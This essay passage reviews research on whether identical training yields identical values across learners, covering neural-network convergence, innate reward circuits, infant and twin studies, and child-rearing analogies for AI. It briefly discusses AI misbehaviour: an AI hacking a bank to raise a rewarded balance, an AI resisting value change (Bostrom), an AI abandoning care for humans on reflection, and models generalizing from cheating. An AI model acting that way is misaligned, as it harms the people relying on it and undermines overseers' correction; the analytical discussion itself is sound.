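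This is good evidence that architecture isn't what makes a network's similarity judgments human-like. It is weaker evidence that networks with different architectures generalize alike, because two networks can agree with people equally often but on different cases.

The networks in that comparison came from many sources. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, had more control because they trained over 600 networks themselves. They varied the architecture, its size and the number of training images, from one per category to the full dataset. They compared the networks with recordings from primate brains and with the mistakes primates make in recognizing objects.

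Some convolutional networks noticeably resembled the brain even before training, while transformers started out less similar and needed more images to catch up. With enough data, the architectures reached similar levels of likeness to brain activity, but that likeness levelled off at about 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even as the likeness in behaviour continued to improve. The kind of data also mattered, since training on handwritten digits hardly helped.

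It is unclear whether a child's moral education is more like training on a little data or on a lot. A child sees an enormous number of objects but may attend only two or three funerals before growing up. If values depend on a few important experiences, the relevant results are those from networks trained on little data, whose architecture affected how they generalized.

Different networks may converge because natural images have a structure that any good learner picks up. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions along which networks with different layouts, tasks and training data represent images. The dimensions the networks shared were also the ones that best matched human brain scans. Fewer than ten of these per network preserved most of its similarity to the brain. This fits an earlier finding by Storrs, Kietzmann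 and colleagues, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, that nine network layouts could all predict activity in a human visual area after training and fitting.

The representations that networks share can still leave out a lot. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) tested 14 convolutional networks and found that none fully captured how higher visual areas represent real objects, regardless of architecture or training. *Representation Biases* (2026) adds that networks represent some features much more strongly than others for reasons unrelated to the features' importance. So two networks could look alike because their strongest features match, and still differ in a weak feature that affects what they do, perhaps whether a person has consented to something.

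Some studies find a larger role for architecture. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* (2026) describes a network that learns to see motion by predicting what comes next. The network resembled the visual cortex less when the researchers removed its local loops and feedback connections, or when they changed its objective. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023), people learned from a few examples which pictures belonged to a category or brought a reward. Both a network's size and its training data affected how well its representations predicted people's choices, whereas Muttenthaler and colleagues had found no effect of size.

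Even complete convergence in vision would not show whether different networks with the same training acquire the same values. All learners see the same edges, textures and objects, and a network that represents them badly makes more errors. There is no comparable pressure from the world to agree about which outcomes are good. For a learner trained by reinforcement, only rewards can create that pressure, and only in the situations where the learner receives them.

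### Copies that differ only by chance

Networks with the same architecture can also generalize differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of a small final layer and in the order of the training examples.

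On ordinary test sentences, all the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on pairs of sentences that use the same words in a different order. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. The copies scored between 0% and 66% on these pairs, where guessing would have given 50%. Many had apparently learned that one sentence follows from another if it uses the same words, a shortcut that works well on the ordinary test.

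Later work suggests that the copies had found distinct solutions, not more or less advanced versions of the same one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding that the copies fall into two groups, one using grammar and the other using the shortcut. Researchers can gradually change one copy into another in the same group without making it much worse at the original task, but they can't do this between groups.

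Chan cites the BERT experiment as a classic case of path dependence. The experiment also provides a baseline for testing the claim that generalization doesn't depend on architecture. Networks with different architectures would have to differ more than networks with the same architecture do before the difference could be attributed to architecture, so an experiment with one network of each kind would show very little. The result is also a problem for a developer who relies on repeating a successful training process, because the next network may generalize differently even with the same architecture and data.

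Chan's doubts about architecture come from looking inside small networks that had learned clock arithmetic, in which nine plus five makes two. The networks add by converting numbers into waves of particular frequencies. A one-layer transformer used three to five main frequencies, while a simpler kind of network with about as many parameters used up to fifty. Chance also affected the frequencies. Among four transformers that saw the same data at every step and differed only in their random start, three settled on four frequencies and one on three, and the frequencies themselves varied. Networks can add correctly in any of these ways, so the comparison shows a difference in mechanism. Chan expects such differences to affect generalization. However, Chan also expects most future systems to combine large transformers in new ways, which may change how values form less than switching to a different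 basic architecture would.

### Preferences that pass between models

A more recent experiment, reported by Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured a preference, although a trivial one. They trained "teacher" models to favour a particular animal, had them write sequences of numbers, and then trained "student" models on the numbers. Students often came to favour the same animal, although the numbers had no apparent connection with it. Researchers call this subliminal learning. Tang and colleagues write that earlier experiments by Cloud and colleagues had found no such transfer between models with different random starting weights, which suggested that teacher and student had to share a starting point.

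The new experiments varied what the teacher and student had in common. The researchers counted a transfer as clear if the student favoured the animal more than any comparison student did. For students with a clear transfer, the last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming the animal.

| Teacher and student | Runs with a clear transfer | Median rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
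| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Networks therefore don't need a shared starting point to generalize alike, but it helps a great deal. Training that gives one network a strong preference may leave another almost unchanged, so the same training may not produce the same values.

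The drop from the first row to the fourth happens within a single architecture. Changing the architecture as well seems to make little further difference, although the comparisons used different sets of models and aren't exactly equivalent. This roughly fits Chan's phrase, since transfer depends heavily on the student's history and much less on its architecture. The relative importance of starting weights and data also varied. Among the OLMo models, sharing the training text mattered slightly more than sharing the starting weights.

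This was a weak test of architecture, because Pythia and OLMo are both transformers and were also trained on different text. Lists of numbers are also unusual training data. Tang and colleagues mention two studies in which preferences passed between different model families through ordinary prose, which can carry more meaning. Different networks might generalize more alike from meaningful text than from data whose effect depends on accidental details of their wiring.

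None of these experiments gave different architectures the same rewards and then compared what they learned to value. The coin game would be a good test. Researchers could train a hundred convolutional agents and a hundred transformers on levels where the coin is always at the end, then move the coin and see where each agent goes. If architecture makes little difference, the two groups should differ no more than two random groups of agents with the same architecture.

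The hard part would be keeping the learning history the same, because an agent's behaviour determines what it experiences. An agent that learns to jump early will reach more coins than one that keeps falling into pits, even on identical levels. Researchers could avoid this by training every agent on recordings of the same games, but then no agent would learn from the results of its own choices, as a child does.

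## Innate reward: what the genome contributes to human values

Two learners can live through the same events and have different learning histories, because an event may reward one and not the other. In people, genes largely determine which events count as rewards. Pope and Turner think that genes supply simple rewards and general settings for learning, and that values develop from these through experience. Several critics think that genes contribute much more, and that the innate part of the human process will be the hardest to reproduce.

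### Why genes can't point to a concept

Many people fear death. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner argued that evolution couldn't have produced this fear by favouring genes that directly connect the thought of death to a fear response. As with the concept of juice, nobody could identify in advance which neurons will come to represent death, so genes can't specify a connection to them.

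Turner compares this with a developer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, the network has no concept of a tree, and the developer can't predict which of its units will come to represent one. This makes it hard to write a program in advance that counts the trees the network represents as existing.

By the same reasoning, genes can't build a circuit that fires whenever a person thinks about their family, considers cheating on a partner or notices that someone has higher status. But they can build circuits that use signals from fixed places in the body. The cells that carry signals out of the eye, for example, are in a predictable place, so a circuit attached to them could detect something like a cute face and trigger reward.

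The argument might not hold if the concept of a person formed in roughly the same place in every brain, where an innate circuit could detect it. Turner replies that people born blind develop very different functional brain areas. A circuit that checked the usual place would miss their concept of a person, yet they still care about others. In 2022 he put the chance that genes can access several such mental events at between 3% and 8%. He raised it to 30% in October 2024, after the discovery of gradient routing, a training method that confines what a network learns from chosen data to a chosen part of the network. This method lets developers reserve a region for a concept before the network learns it, and genes might be able to do the same in the brain.

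Commenters on Turner's essay suggested that genes could shape values less directly. Animals had circuits that regulated hunger and other bodily states long before they had a large cortex. The cortex can sense those states, so genes could set goals in terms of them, and the cortex could learn which things in the world affect the body. Turner found this plausible, though he didn't see how it would make love for one's family much easier to specify.

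Another commenter pointed to imprinting, in which a newly hatched bird becomes attached to its mother. A crude innate detector only has to pick out the right learned concept for a short time early in life, and then the concept can take over from the detector. Because the detector is crude, a gosling can become attached to a person instead. Fear of snakes may develop in a related way, since some researchers now think that people are born inclined to notice snake-like shapes rather than to fear them. Noticing snakes more often gives people more chances to learn the fear.

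Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, rejected the argument altogether. He said it would also imply that genes can't build a spine or an inner ear, since they have no access to a finished one either. They don't need it, because natural selection keeps whichever variants work. Pope replied that he and Turner were making a narrower claim, about how a fixed circuit can connect to a model of the world that the brain has to learn. The distinction seems right, because a spine has the same parts in the same places in nearly everyone, whereas people's concepts of death differ and some young children have none.

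### What infants prefer

If Turner is right, a newborn can't prefer people for being helpful, though it might respond to some simple feature of how helpful people move. Psychologists have studied infants' preferences for nearly twenty years.

The best-known experiment is by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007). Infants of six and ten months watched a character with eyes try to climb a hill. A helper pushed it up, and a hinderer pushed it down. When offered the helper and the hinderer, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Infants also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and a neutral character to the hinderer.

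Scarf and colleagues (2012) offered a simpler explanation in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*. In the original shows, the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, so the infants might have liked the helper because they associated it with the fun of the bouncing. When the researchers made the climber bounce after the hinderer pushed it down, infants tended to choose the hinderer.

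The largest test found no reliable preference for the helper. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025), 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, and included 567 of them in the analysis. In the helping condition, 49.34% of infants preferred the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

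*Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis begun in response to this failure, pooled 181 results from 4,036 infants and toddlers. It covered many kinds of good and bad behaviour, such as comforting and fair sharing, and estimated that 64% of children preferred the better-behaved character. This is hard to reconcile with the 49% in the hill experiment, particularly because the preference was much the same across scenarios. The meta-analysis detected no publication bias, but studies with larger samples found smaller effects, so 64% may be too high.

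Even if older infants have the preference, they have had months to learn it, so a newer study tested five-day-old babies. The babies saw two looping videos side by side, one of a character approaching or helping another and one of a character avoiding or hindering another. In all three experiments, the babies looked longer at the friendlier video. In *Kindness counts*, the University of British Columbia's account of the study, Hamlin says that babies this young sleep most of the time and see poorly at a distance, so they are very unlikely to have learned the preference entirely from experience.

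The newborn result is good evidence that something innate draws babies' attention to certain interactions. But babies can look longer at an event without approving of it, and helping and hindering differ visually. A circuit that responded to two shapes moving together would be the kind of simple sensory circuit that Turner's argument allows.

*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) shows that the preference is still limited near the end of the first year. Infants who watched puppet shows online looked more at a puppet that always returned a lost ball than at one that always took it away. The evidence for a preference was mixed when a puppet acted out of character once after four consistent acts, and absent when the out-of-character act came first. An adult would easily forgive a puppet one lapse in five, so most of what adults mean by judging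 character must develop later.

### A learner and its teacher

Steven Byrnes agrees with Turner that genes can't wire up learned concepts directly, but he gives innate reward a much larger role than Turner does. He divides the brain into learning and steering subsystems, a division Marblestone adopted, and explains it in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026.

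He estimates that the learning subsystem takes up more than 90% of the human brain's volume. It includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, makes up the rest.

Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to the part of a tax program that contains the tax rules. A programmer can't derive those rules from general principles and has to write each one for its purpose. Likewise, each innate rule has its own purpose. One produces goosebumps in the cold. Another responds to undernourishment by creating a feeling of hunger, lowering fertility and sensitivity to pain, and starting to reward the cortex for finding food.

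Such rules need their own source of information about the world, which is why mammals process vision twice. When a dark shape expands above a mouse, the mouse runs away, because a bird may be diving at it. The visual cortex might learn to recognize that shape, but genes can't specify which neurons will do so. The superior colliculus, a separate visual area in the brainstem, has a fixed layout, so genes can connect it to an escape circuit.

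Byrnes supports the division partly by comparing species. A region roughly matching the learning subsystem without the cerebellum fills 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. He infers that flexible intelligence needs a very large learning subsystem. But a region's size is weak evidence of its influence on values, because a small steering subsystem could still determine what an animal with a large learning subsystem learns to want.

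In *Asterisk*, Marblestone cites as further evidence a 2023 *Nature* study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. A collection of special rules should need many specialized parts, whereas a general-purpose learner can be built from a few parts repeated many times. However, these regions also regulate temperature, hormones and breathing, so many of the cell types may have nothing to do with reward.

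Experiments on particular circuits provide more direct evidence. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the mouse rejoins others. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found another hypothalamic circuit that helps control when mice mate. At least some social motives therefore have specialized innate circuits.

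### How an innate reward reaches a learned idea

This account has to explain how a fixed set of rules can respond to ideas it cannot represent. Marblestone's example is the shame of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The steering subsystem apparently produces part of that feeling, but it has no concept of a scientist or a professional reputation.

Byrnes proposes that the brain contains predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. One of them might predict crying. At first it receives signals from many neurons in the cortex. Each time the person cries, or doesn't, the predictor strengthens connections from neurons that helped it predict correctly and weakens the rest. After enough practice, a sad thought can activate the predictor without any physical cause for tears. The steering subsystem receives this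 prediction and can base a reward on it, although it never represents the thought itself.

Laughter may develop this way. Byrnes thinks an innate circuit triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is otherwise safe, as when someone tickles a baby. A predictor of laughter would gradually learn that other situations have the same mixture of threat and safety, so that an adult eventually laughs at an awkward remark. Researchers who tickled rats have found circuits of roughly this kind.

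Birdsong shows that innate reward can depend on something learned. A young songbird memorizes an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to or further from the memorized song than expected. When the bird sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses these error signals, so the song stays the same. Genes evidently provide for a reward based on how closely the bird's singing matches whatever song it has memorized, even though they can't contain that song.

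Marblestone also mentions that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of their learning centre. This fits Byrnes's suggestion that the human brain has hundreds or thousands of separate predictors. But Marblestone acknowledges that the details of the theory are far from validated, and he thinks testing them would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

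If Byrnes is broadly right, reinforcement still forms values, as the first premise requires, but it needs more innate material than Pope and Turner implied when they described the innate reward circuits as crude. He guesses that describing those circuits would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes. A developer could more easily write out the reward function than a finished set of human values, but would still need to discover those thousands of lines.

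### Three kinds of innate drive

Byrnes calls the components of a reward function innate drives. They differ from explicit goals such as getting out of debt, which people form by combining drives with what they have learned. He sorts the drives an AI developer might include into three categories, by whether intelligence requires them and whether humans have them.

| Category | Possible examples | In people | In future AI, by default |
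|---|---|---|---|
| A: needed for general intelligence | Curiosity; attention to speech and human activity | Yes | Yes |
| B: the other human drives | The social instincts behind love, guilt and fairness; hunger; disgust; awe | Usually, with variation | No |
| C: drives found in no animal | Increasing a bank balance; inventing a better solar cell | No | Yes |

The drives in category A may matter only early in training, when a system knows too little to discover that seeking information is useful. A system that already knows a lot can discover that seeking information helps it design solar cells, and will then explore without being innately curious. Curiosity alone might also lead a learner to study the shapes of clouds forever, so Byrnes suspects that the learner also needs a push towards people and language. Human newborns seem to have one, since innate mechanisms direct their attention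 to faces and speech.

Byrnes argues that social instincts don't belong in category A, because high-functioning sociopaths show that people can become intelligent without them. He has known a couple of them well, and says they understood language, science and other people, and could carry out elaborate plans. They could answer questions about what is honourable or just, but the answers didn't motivate them. They had some social drives, since they were more interested in manipulating people than toys, but these drives differed greatly from most people's.

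A couple of acquaintances are weak evidence, and Byrnes doesn't show that innate drives, rather than experiences, made them different. He also mentions people with autism, people with schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and hardly feels negative social emotions. All have general intelligence, although their social motives vary widely. The argument needs only one clear case of someone who understands morality and is not moved by it, so it seems safe to conclude that a system intelligent enough to understand people will not necessarily care about them.

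Byrnes doesn't expect developers to include the drives in category B by default, because nobody knows how the brain implements them and a system can be useful without them. A drive from category C is easier to write. A developer who wanted an AI to make money would probably reward increases in a bank balance, which would work until the AI became capable of hacking the bank. Even a drive to do whatever a supervisor wants falls into category C, though nobody yet knows how to implement it.

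### The same events with different rewards

A small calculation shows how much a single drive can matter. Two children each help a classmate six times, in the same circumstances. The classmate smiles every time, and a teacher sees the first, third and fifth times and praises the child for them. Helping takes effort, which reduces each child's reward by 0.5 units. The first child has an innate reward of 1.5 for a smile and none for praise, and the second has the reverse.

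Each child has one input for "someone needs help" and another for "a teacher is watching", and both weights start at 0. As in the earlier example, p is the probability of helping. After each occasion, the weight of every active input changes by the net reward times (1 − p). The first child always receives a net reward of 1. The second receives 1 when the teacher is present and −0.5 when she is absent.

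| Child | Helps with the teacher watching | Helps with nobody watching |
|---|---|---|
| Before the six occasions | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rewarded by smiles | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Rewarded by praise | 0.82 | 0.62 |

The same things happened to the children, but they learned different lessons. They will now behave differently, so their experiences will begin to diverge too. "The same training" therefore has to include the same innate reward. A developer who gave a network a complete record of a human childhood, but used a different reward, would not have reproduced the child's training.

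Someone who counted innate reward as architecture would say instead that one upbringing had produced different values in different architectures, but a developer would still have to supply the missing reward. Reward and layout also aren't fully separate in the brain. Byrnes's category A includes whatever the steering subsystem does to help set up the learner. The steering subsystem sends different reward and error signals to different parts of the learning subsystem, and only some parts receive the main reward. The routing of those signals is part of the layout, even if reward itself counts as part of training. A network that received the right rewards through a single channel might still learn something different from them than a brain would.

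### What heritability can and can't show

Miller's main criticism of shard theory came from behaviour genetics, the study of how genetic differences contribute to differences in behaviour. *The heritability of human values* (Miller, 2022) argues that the theory treats people too much like blank slates, who all share a few rewards and get their values from experience.

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that goes with genetic differences:

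h² = genetic variance / total variance.

Researchers often estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. The simplest method doubles the difference between the identical twins' correlation on a trait and the fraternal twins' correlation. If identical twins' scores for how much they value tradition correlate at 0.45 and fraternal twins' at 0.25, the estimate is 2 × (0.45 − 0.25), or 40%. In 2015, Polderman and colleagues combined fifty years of twin studies and found an average heritability of 49% across all the traits studied.

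*The genetics of neuroticism and human values* (Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) cites twin studies in which values and personality share some of their genetic variance. The researchers also calculated a polygenic score for neuroticism, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The score was related to people's whole pattern of values, with the association rising and falling in a wave around Schwartz's circle, a standard model that places compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides.

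Miller added that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise between childhood and adulthood. He argued that heritability should fall if genes only set up a reward system before birth and experience then took over. Brain scans from the Human Connectome Project also show genetic influence on structure throughout the brain, including the cortex, which Pope and Turner had described as locally random at birth.

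Pope and Turner replied that their theory concerns how genes influence values and doesn't predict a particular heritability. It probably rules out extreme genetic determinism but is compatible with a heritability of about half, which was also their rough guess for most traits. Genes could affect the strength of each reward, or learning settings such as how curious a child is.

Byrnes replied that he would expect heritability to rise with age, because people need time to find the ways of living that suit their innate rewards. For example, someone whose drives make authoritarian ideas appealing can't adopt those ideas before hearing of them, and is much more likely to have heard of them by adulthood. He also argued that the genetic influence on cortical layout seen in brain scans doesn't mean that the cortex contains ready-made values. An image-recognition network also has a definite large-scale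 layout before training, when its connection strengths are still random.

The two children illustrate why heritability can't show how a value develops. If half the children in a population find smiles rewarding, half find praise rewarding, and all live through the same six occasions, every difference in helping is genetic. Heritability is 100%, even though each child learned to help through reinforcement. If instead every child finds smiles rewarding but some have more chances to help, all the variation comes from experience and heritability is zero. Yet no child would have learned to help without the innate reward.

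For the same reason, a drive that everyone has contributes nothing to heritability, however important it is. This limits what Miller's evidence can show about the values people share, which are the ones developers would most like to reproduce.

Genes can also affect a trait through other people's behaviour. If schools turned away red-haired children, genes for red hair would appear to influence education. *Challenging the utility of polygenic scores for social science* cites causal chains like this, confounding by environment, and our ignorance of the biology as reasons to doubt that polygenic scores explain much about social outcomes.

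Calling a behaviour innate also doesn't explain how it develops. Turner cites a dispute about newly hatched chicks, which peck without any practice. Konrad Lorenz considered pecking innate, but Kuo traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. People can just as easily mistake a learned trait for a universal one. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make one of two equal lines look shorter. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when the shorter-looking line was about a fifth longer than the other, whereas San foragers in the Kalahari were unaffected, perhaps because they had grown up without square-cornered buildings.

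Twin studies give developers a reason to take innate reward seriously. People have very similar brains and broadly similar drives, yet small genetic differences account for a good part of the variation in their values. If some of those differences act through reward, a network with an entirely different reward function could end up with values that differ from any person's much more than people's values differ from each other's.

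### Kindness and the accidents of evolution

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that developers are unlikely to produce human kindness in an AI by giving it social experience and rewarding it for being nice. He is responding to people who hope that any young mind will come to care about others if it grows up among them and does better by treating them well. They point out that sociopaths have not taken over the population. This suggests that sincere concern for others benefits those who have it, at least in human societies, because people can often detect those who only pretend.

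Soares replies that concern is only one way to get the benefits of cooperation. Our ancestors who were kind had more surviving children, probably because others trusted and allied with them. A creature could also earn trust through a long record of honesty, or by letting others inspect its thoughts. Evolution happened to produce kindness in us, and Soares thinks its details depend on our ancestors' surroundings and on how our brains work. These details include how long our patience lasts, which kinds of cheating we notice, and how power corrupts us. They would probably differ in another kind of mind, and the result might not be what we call kindness.

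His main example is empathy. People may understand others with the same machinery they use to understand themselves. If so, imagining someone else's pain could easily cause something like pain in the person imagining it. An AI might represent humans in a format very different from the one it uses for itself, and have no single equivalent of pain. It could then predict suffering accurately without being disturbed by it, even if it had the same training a child gets.

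The example directly challenges the third premise because it describes a case where the same rewards produce different values in a different architecture. It depends on an unproven theory of empathy, and Soares offers it only to illustrate a more general point. But his opponents have an equally weak basis for generalizing. Humans are the only species known to have developed anything like human morality, so nobody can tell from this one case how many other kinds of mind would have developed it.

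Soares also doubts that kindness would survive an AI's reflection on its own values. An AI might notice that it is kind only when a human is in front of its camera, much as people respond more strongly to a drowning child they can see. A person who notices this inconsistency may decide to care more about distant children, but the AI could resolve it equally well by no longer caring about the humans it sees.

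His argument leads to a wider objection to the comparison with childhood. Parents don't choose which events their child will find rewarding, because evolution settled that over many generations. A developer who has to find a reward function that produces kindness therefore seems to be doing what evolution did rather than what parents do. Evolution is a discouraging precedent, because it selected for having descendants and still produced people who use contraception.

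Pope thinks a person's lifetime of learning is a better comparison for AI training than evolution is. Evolution could change values only between generations, and only indirectly, by adjusting the genes that set up rewards and learning. AI training adjusts the network's connections directly, and developers can choose the network's experiences as well as its rewards. Byrnes similarly compares developers with parents. Parents can't adjust their children's reward circuits or read their thoughts, whereas a developer controls the reward completely and can inspect at least part of what the network has learned.

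This reply shows that developers have better tools than evolution or parents had. But it doesn't establish which events they should reward, a problem that Byrnes, who agrees about the tools, still considers unsolved. Developers may have an example to work from, since every human brain contains a reward function that usually produces some concern for others. Marblestone suggests that neuroscientists could begin by comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts.

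## Upbringing: the same treatment given to different learners

Parents raise kind children without knowing anything about reward circuits. People have therefore suggested since the early days of AI that developers could raise a machine in much the same way. Whether this would work depends on how much of a child's kindness comes from the upbringing rather than from the child. The most useful evidence comes from cases where different learners received similar treatment.

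### The child machine and its descendants

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) traced an adult mind to its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult's. He presumed that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so the program might be short. The education would take about as much work as a human child's.

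Turing wanted a machine that could converse like a person and wasn't discussing values, but he ran into several of the problems in this debate, including how much a teacher can convey through reward. Proudfoot (2017) describes a machine that Turing designed to learn from only two signals. Pain cancelled tentative lines of its program, and pleasure made them permanent. Turing recognized that such signals carry very little information, since each answers at most one yes-or-no question. Picking one word out of a thousand takes about ten such answers, so a pupil would need about 2,000 to discover a poem of 200 words. He therefore wanted most of the teaching to use another channel, such as language. The same limit applies to values. If a person's values contain more detail than their rewards could have conveyed, the rest must have come from prediction, from other people's words or from something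 innate.

Turing also doubted that the first child machine would be a good one. He proposed teaching one, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. He compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. His proposal therefore required developers to search for the right learner as well as educate it.

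In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes a version of the idea for values, which he calls associative value accretion. According to *Superintelligence 20*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, the AI would start with machinery for forming appropriate new values as it interacts with its environment, as humans appear to. Bostrom doubted that developers could copy the human machinery, because evolution took a very long time to produce it and it is probably closely fitted to the human brain.

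He added in a footnote that an AI that maximized a utility function might resist further education, since it would achieve less of what it currently wanted if its wants changed. People don't usually try to switch off the process that changes their values, partly because they are not well described as maximizing a utility function. One member of the reading group asked why an AI should fit that description so much better than a person does. If shard theory is right about networks, a young AI would not fit it well. But Udell's law student, who turned down a place to protect her other values, suggests that resistance to value change doesn't require a utility function.

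The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, recommends caregivers as a model for alignment. She points out that parents have always had to produce independent minds that share their values. Children can also change or reject those values, and she counts this among the strengths of human care, though a developer who wanted a powerful system to be reliably kind might not.

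### The detached lever

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in 2008, in an essay called *Detached Lever Fallacy*. The name comes from a science-fiction show in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass straight through asteroids. Their captain pries a control lever off its bridge and takes it back to his own ship, which can then do the same. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery it had controlled. Yudkowsky thinks that loving parents are a lever and that the machinery is inside the child. His argument runs roughly as follows:

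1. A response that depends on the environment needs more built-in machinery than one that doesn't. An animal that always grows a thick coat needs only the means to grow it. An animal that grows one in cold weather also needs a way to sense cold and a connection from that sense to the coat.
2. Becoming kind because one's parents were kind is a response of this sort.
3. People overlook the machinery because every human has it. Only the upbringing varies, so the upbringing seems to do all the work.
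4. An AI will have such machinery only if its programmers write it, "line by line".
5. Kind parents will therefore not make an AI kind. Programmers who did know how to build the machinery would find it easier to build an AI that was kind however anyone raised it.

To show how much machinery it takes to absorb a culture, Yudkowsky suggests trying to raise a fish as a Mormon or send a lizard to college. He also mentions creole languages, which arise when children who grow up hearing a mixture of broken languages end up speaking a fully grammatical one. The children must be contributing something they did not hear.

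The fourth premise was right about the programs Yudkowsky was criticizing, in which someone had typed facts such as "apple is a fruit", but it fits modern networks poorly because they acquire their responses from data. MacDiarmid and colleagues' models, for example, learned a different lesson from cheating when they had been told it was acceptable, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

This also weakens the first premise. A response that depends on the environment is still more complex than one that doesn't, but the extra complexity can come from the training data as well as from the designer. A language model trained on human writing has read many accounts of how people respond to kindness and cruelty, so it is better placed than the lizard to learn such responses. The last step fails too, because nobody knows how to write unconditional kindness into a program, whereas training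 often produces kindness that holds only in some situations.

The third premise is still valid, and it matters most for the comparison with childhood. If every child already has what a learner needs to benefit from a good home, evidence from ordinary families can't show what that is. The creole example is still valid too. McCoy and colleagues' networks also went beyond their data when they learned to form questions, and what they added depended on their architecture. Yudkowsky expects something similar of values. He thinks humans raised by aliens would probably end up with a culture that looked much more human than their foster parents' culture.

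His most quoted example is less useful. He writes that an AI that only wants to make paperclips will still want to make them after a loving childhood. This is plausible, but the AI in his example has a fixed goal before its childhood starts, whereas a network with random connection strengths has no goal yet.

In an article for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, Ben Goertzel reports Richard Loosemore's view that an AI that has been taught certain values, and acts on them in many contexts, probably holds them in all contexts. Safety training improved the behavior of MacDiarmid and colleagues' model in chats but not in longer tasks, which counts against this view. Upbringing can affect a network, but only experiments that give different learners the same upbringing can show which of them respond to it as a child does.

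### A chimpanzee and a boy

In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a seven-month-old chimpanzee named Gua into their home and raised her for nine months alongside their son Donald, who was ten months old when she arrived. They tried to treat the two alike, and described the results in *The Ape and the Child* (1933). Gua adapted well to the household. At first she responded to more spoken requests than Donald, but he overtook her, and she never learned to talk.

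The experiment supports Yudkowsky's claim that the same treatment has different effects on different animals, but it can't show much more. It involved only one child and one chimpanzee, Gua, who had spent her first months with her own mother. Chimpanzees also mature faster than children, so the two were at different stages of development at any age. The clearest difference between them was in speech, which is an ability, not a value. It is much harder to tell from the record whether Gua had begun to care about different things.

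### Wolves and dogs

Wolves and dogs make a better comparison, because they are closely related and researchers can raise whole litters of each. Salomons and colleagues (2021) tested 44 dog puppies and 37 wolf puppies between 5 and 18 weeks old. The dogs were more attracted to people, made more eye contact and were better at following human gestures. The two groups performed similarly on tests of memory and self-control that did not involve people. *Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing* reports that the wolves had much more human contact than the dogs, so the difference in upbringing should have favoured the wolves.

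The gap may widen with age. *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* describes tests in which a person pointed at a container. At eight weeks, wolves and dogs followed a simple gesture about equally well, although the wolves struggled and bit more when someone held them. The dogs did much better at four months, when the gesture was harder.

Neither result shows whether wolves can become attached to the people who raise them. In an early test, researchers in Budapest gave each wolf pup its own foster parent, who raised it at home. At 16 weeks old, the pups did not treat this person differently from a stranger, but dogs raised in a similar way did. According to *Differences in greeting behaviour towards humans with varying levels of familiarity*, the researchers concluded that wolves might lack the capacity for attachment to humans, and that dogs might have evolved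 it during domestication.

Hansen Wheat, Larsson and colleagues (2022), in *Human‐directed attachment behavior in wolves suggests standing ancestral variation*, reached the opposite conclusion. They hand-raised 10 wolves and 12 Alaskan huskies in the same way from the age of ten days. At 23 weeks, each animal took a version of the Strange Situation Test, which psychologists designed to study infants' attachment to their mothers. Over seven two-minute episodes, a familiar caregiver and a stranger took turns entering and leaving a room.

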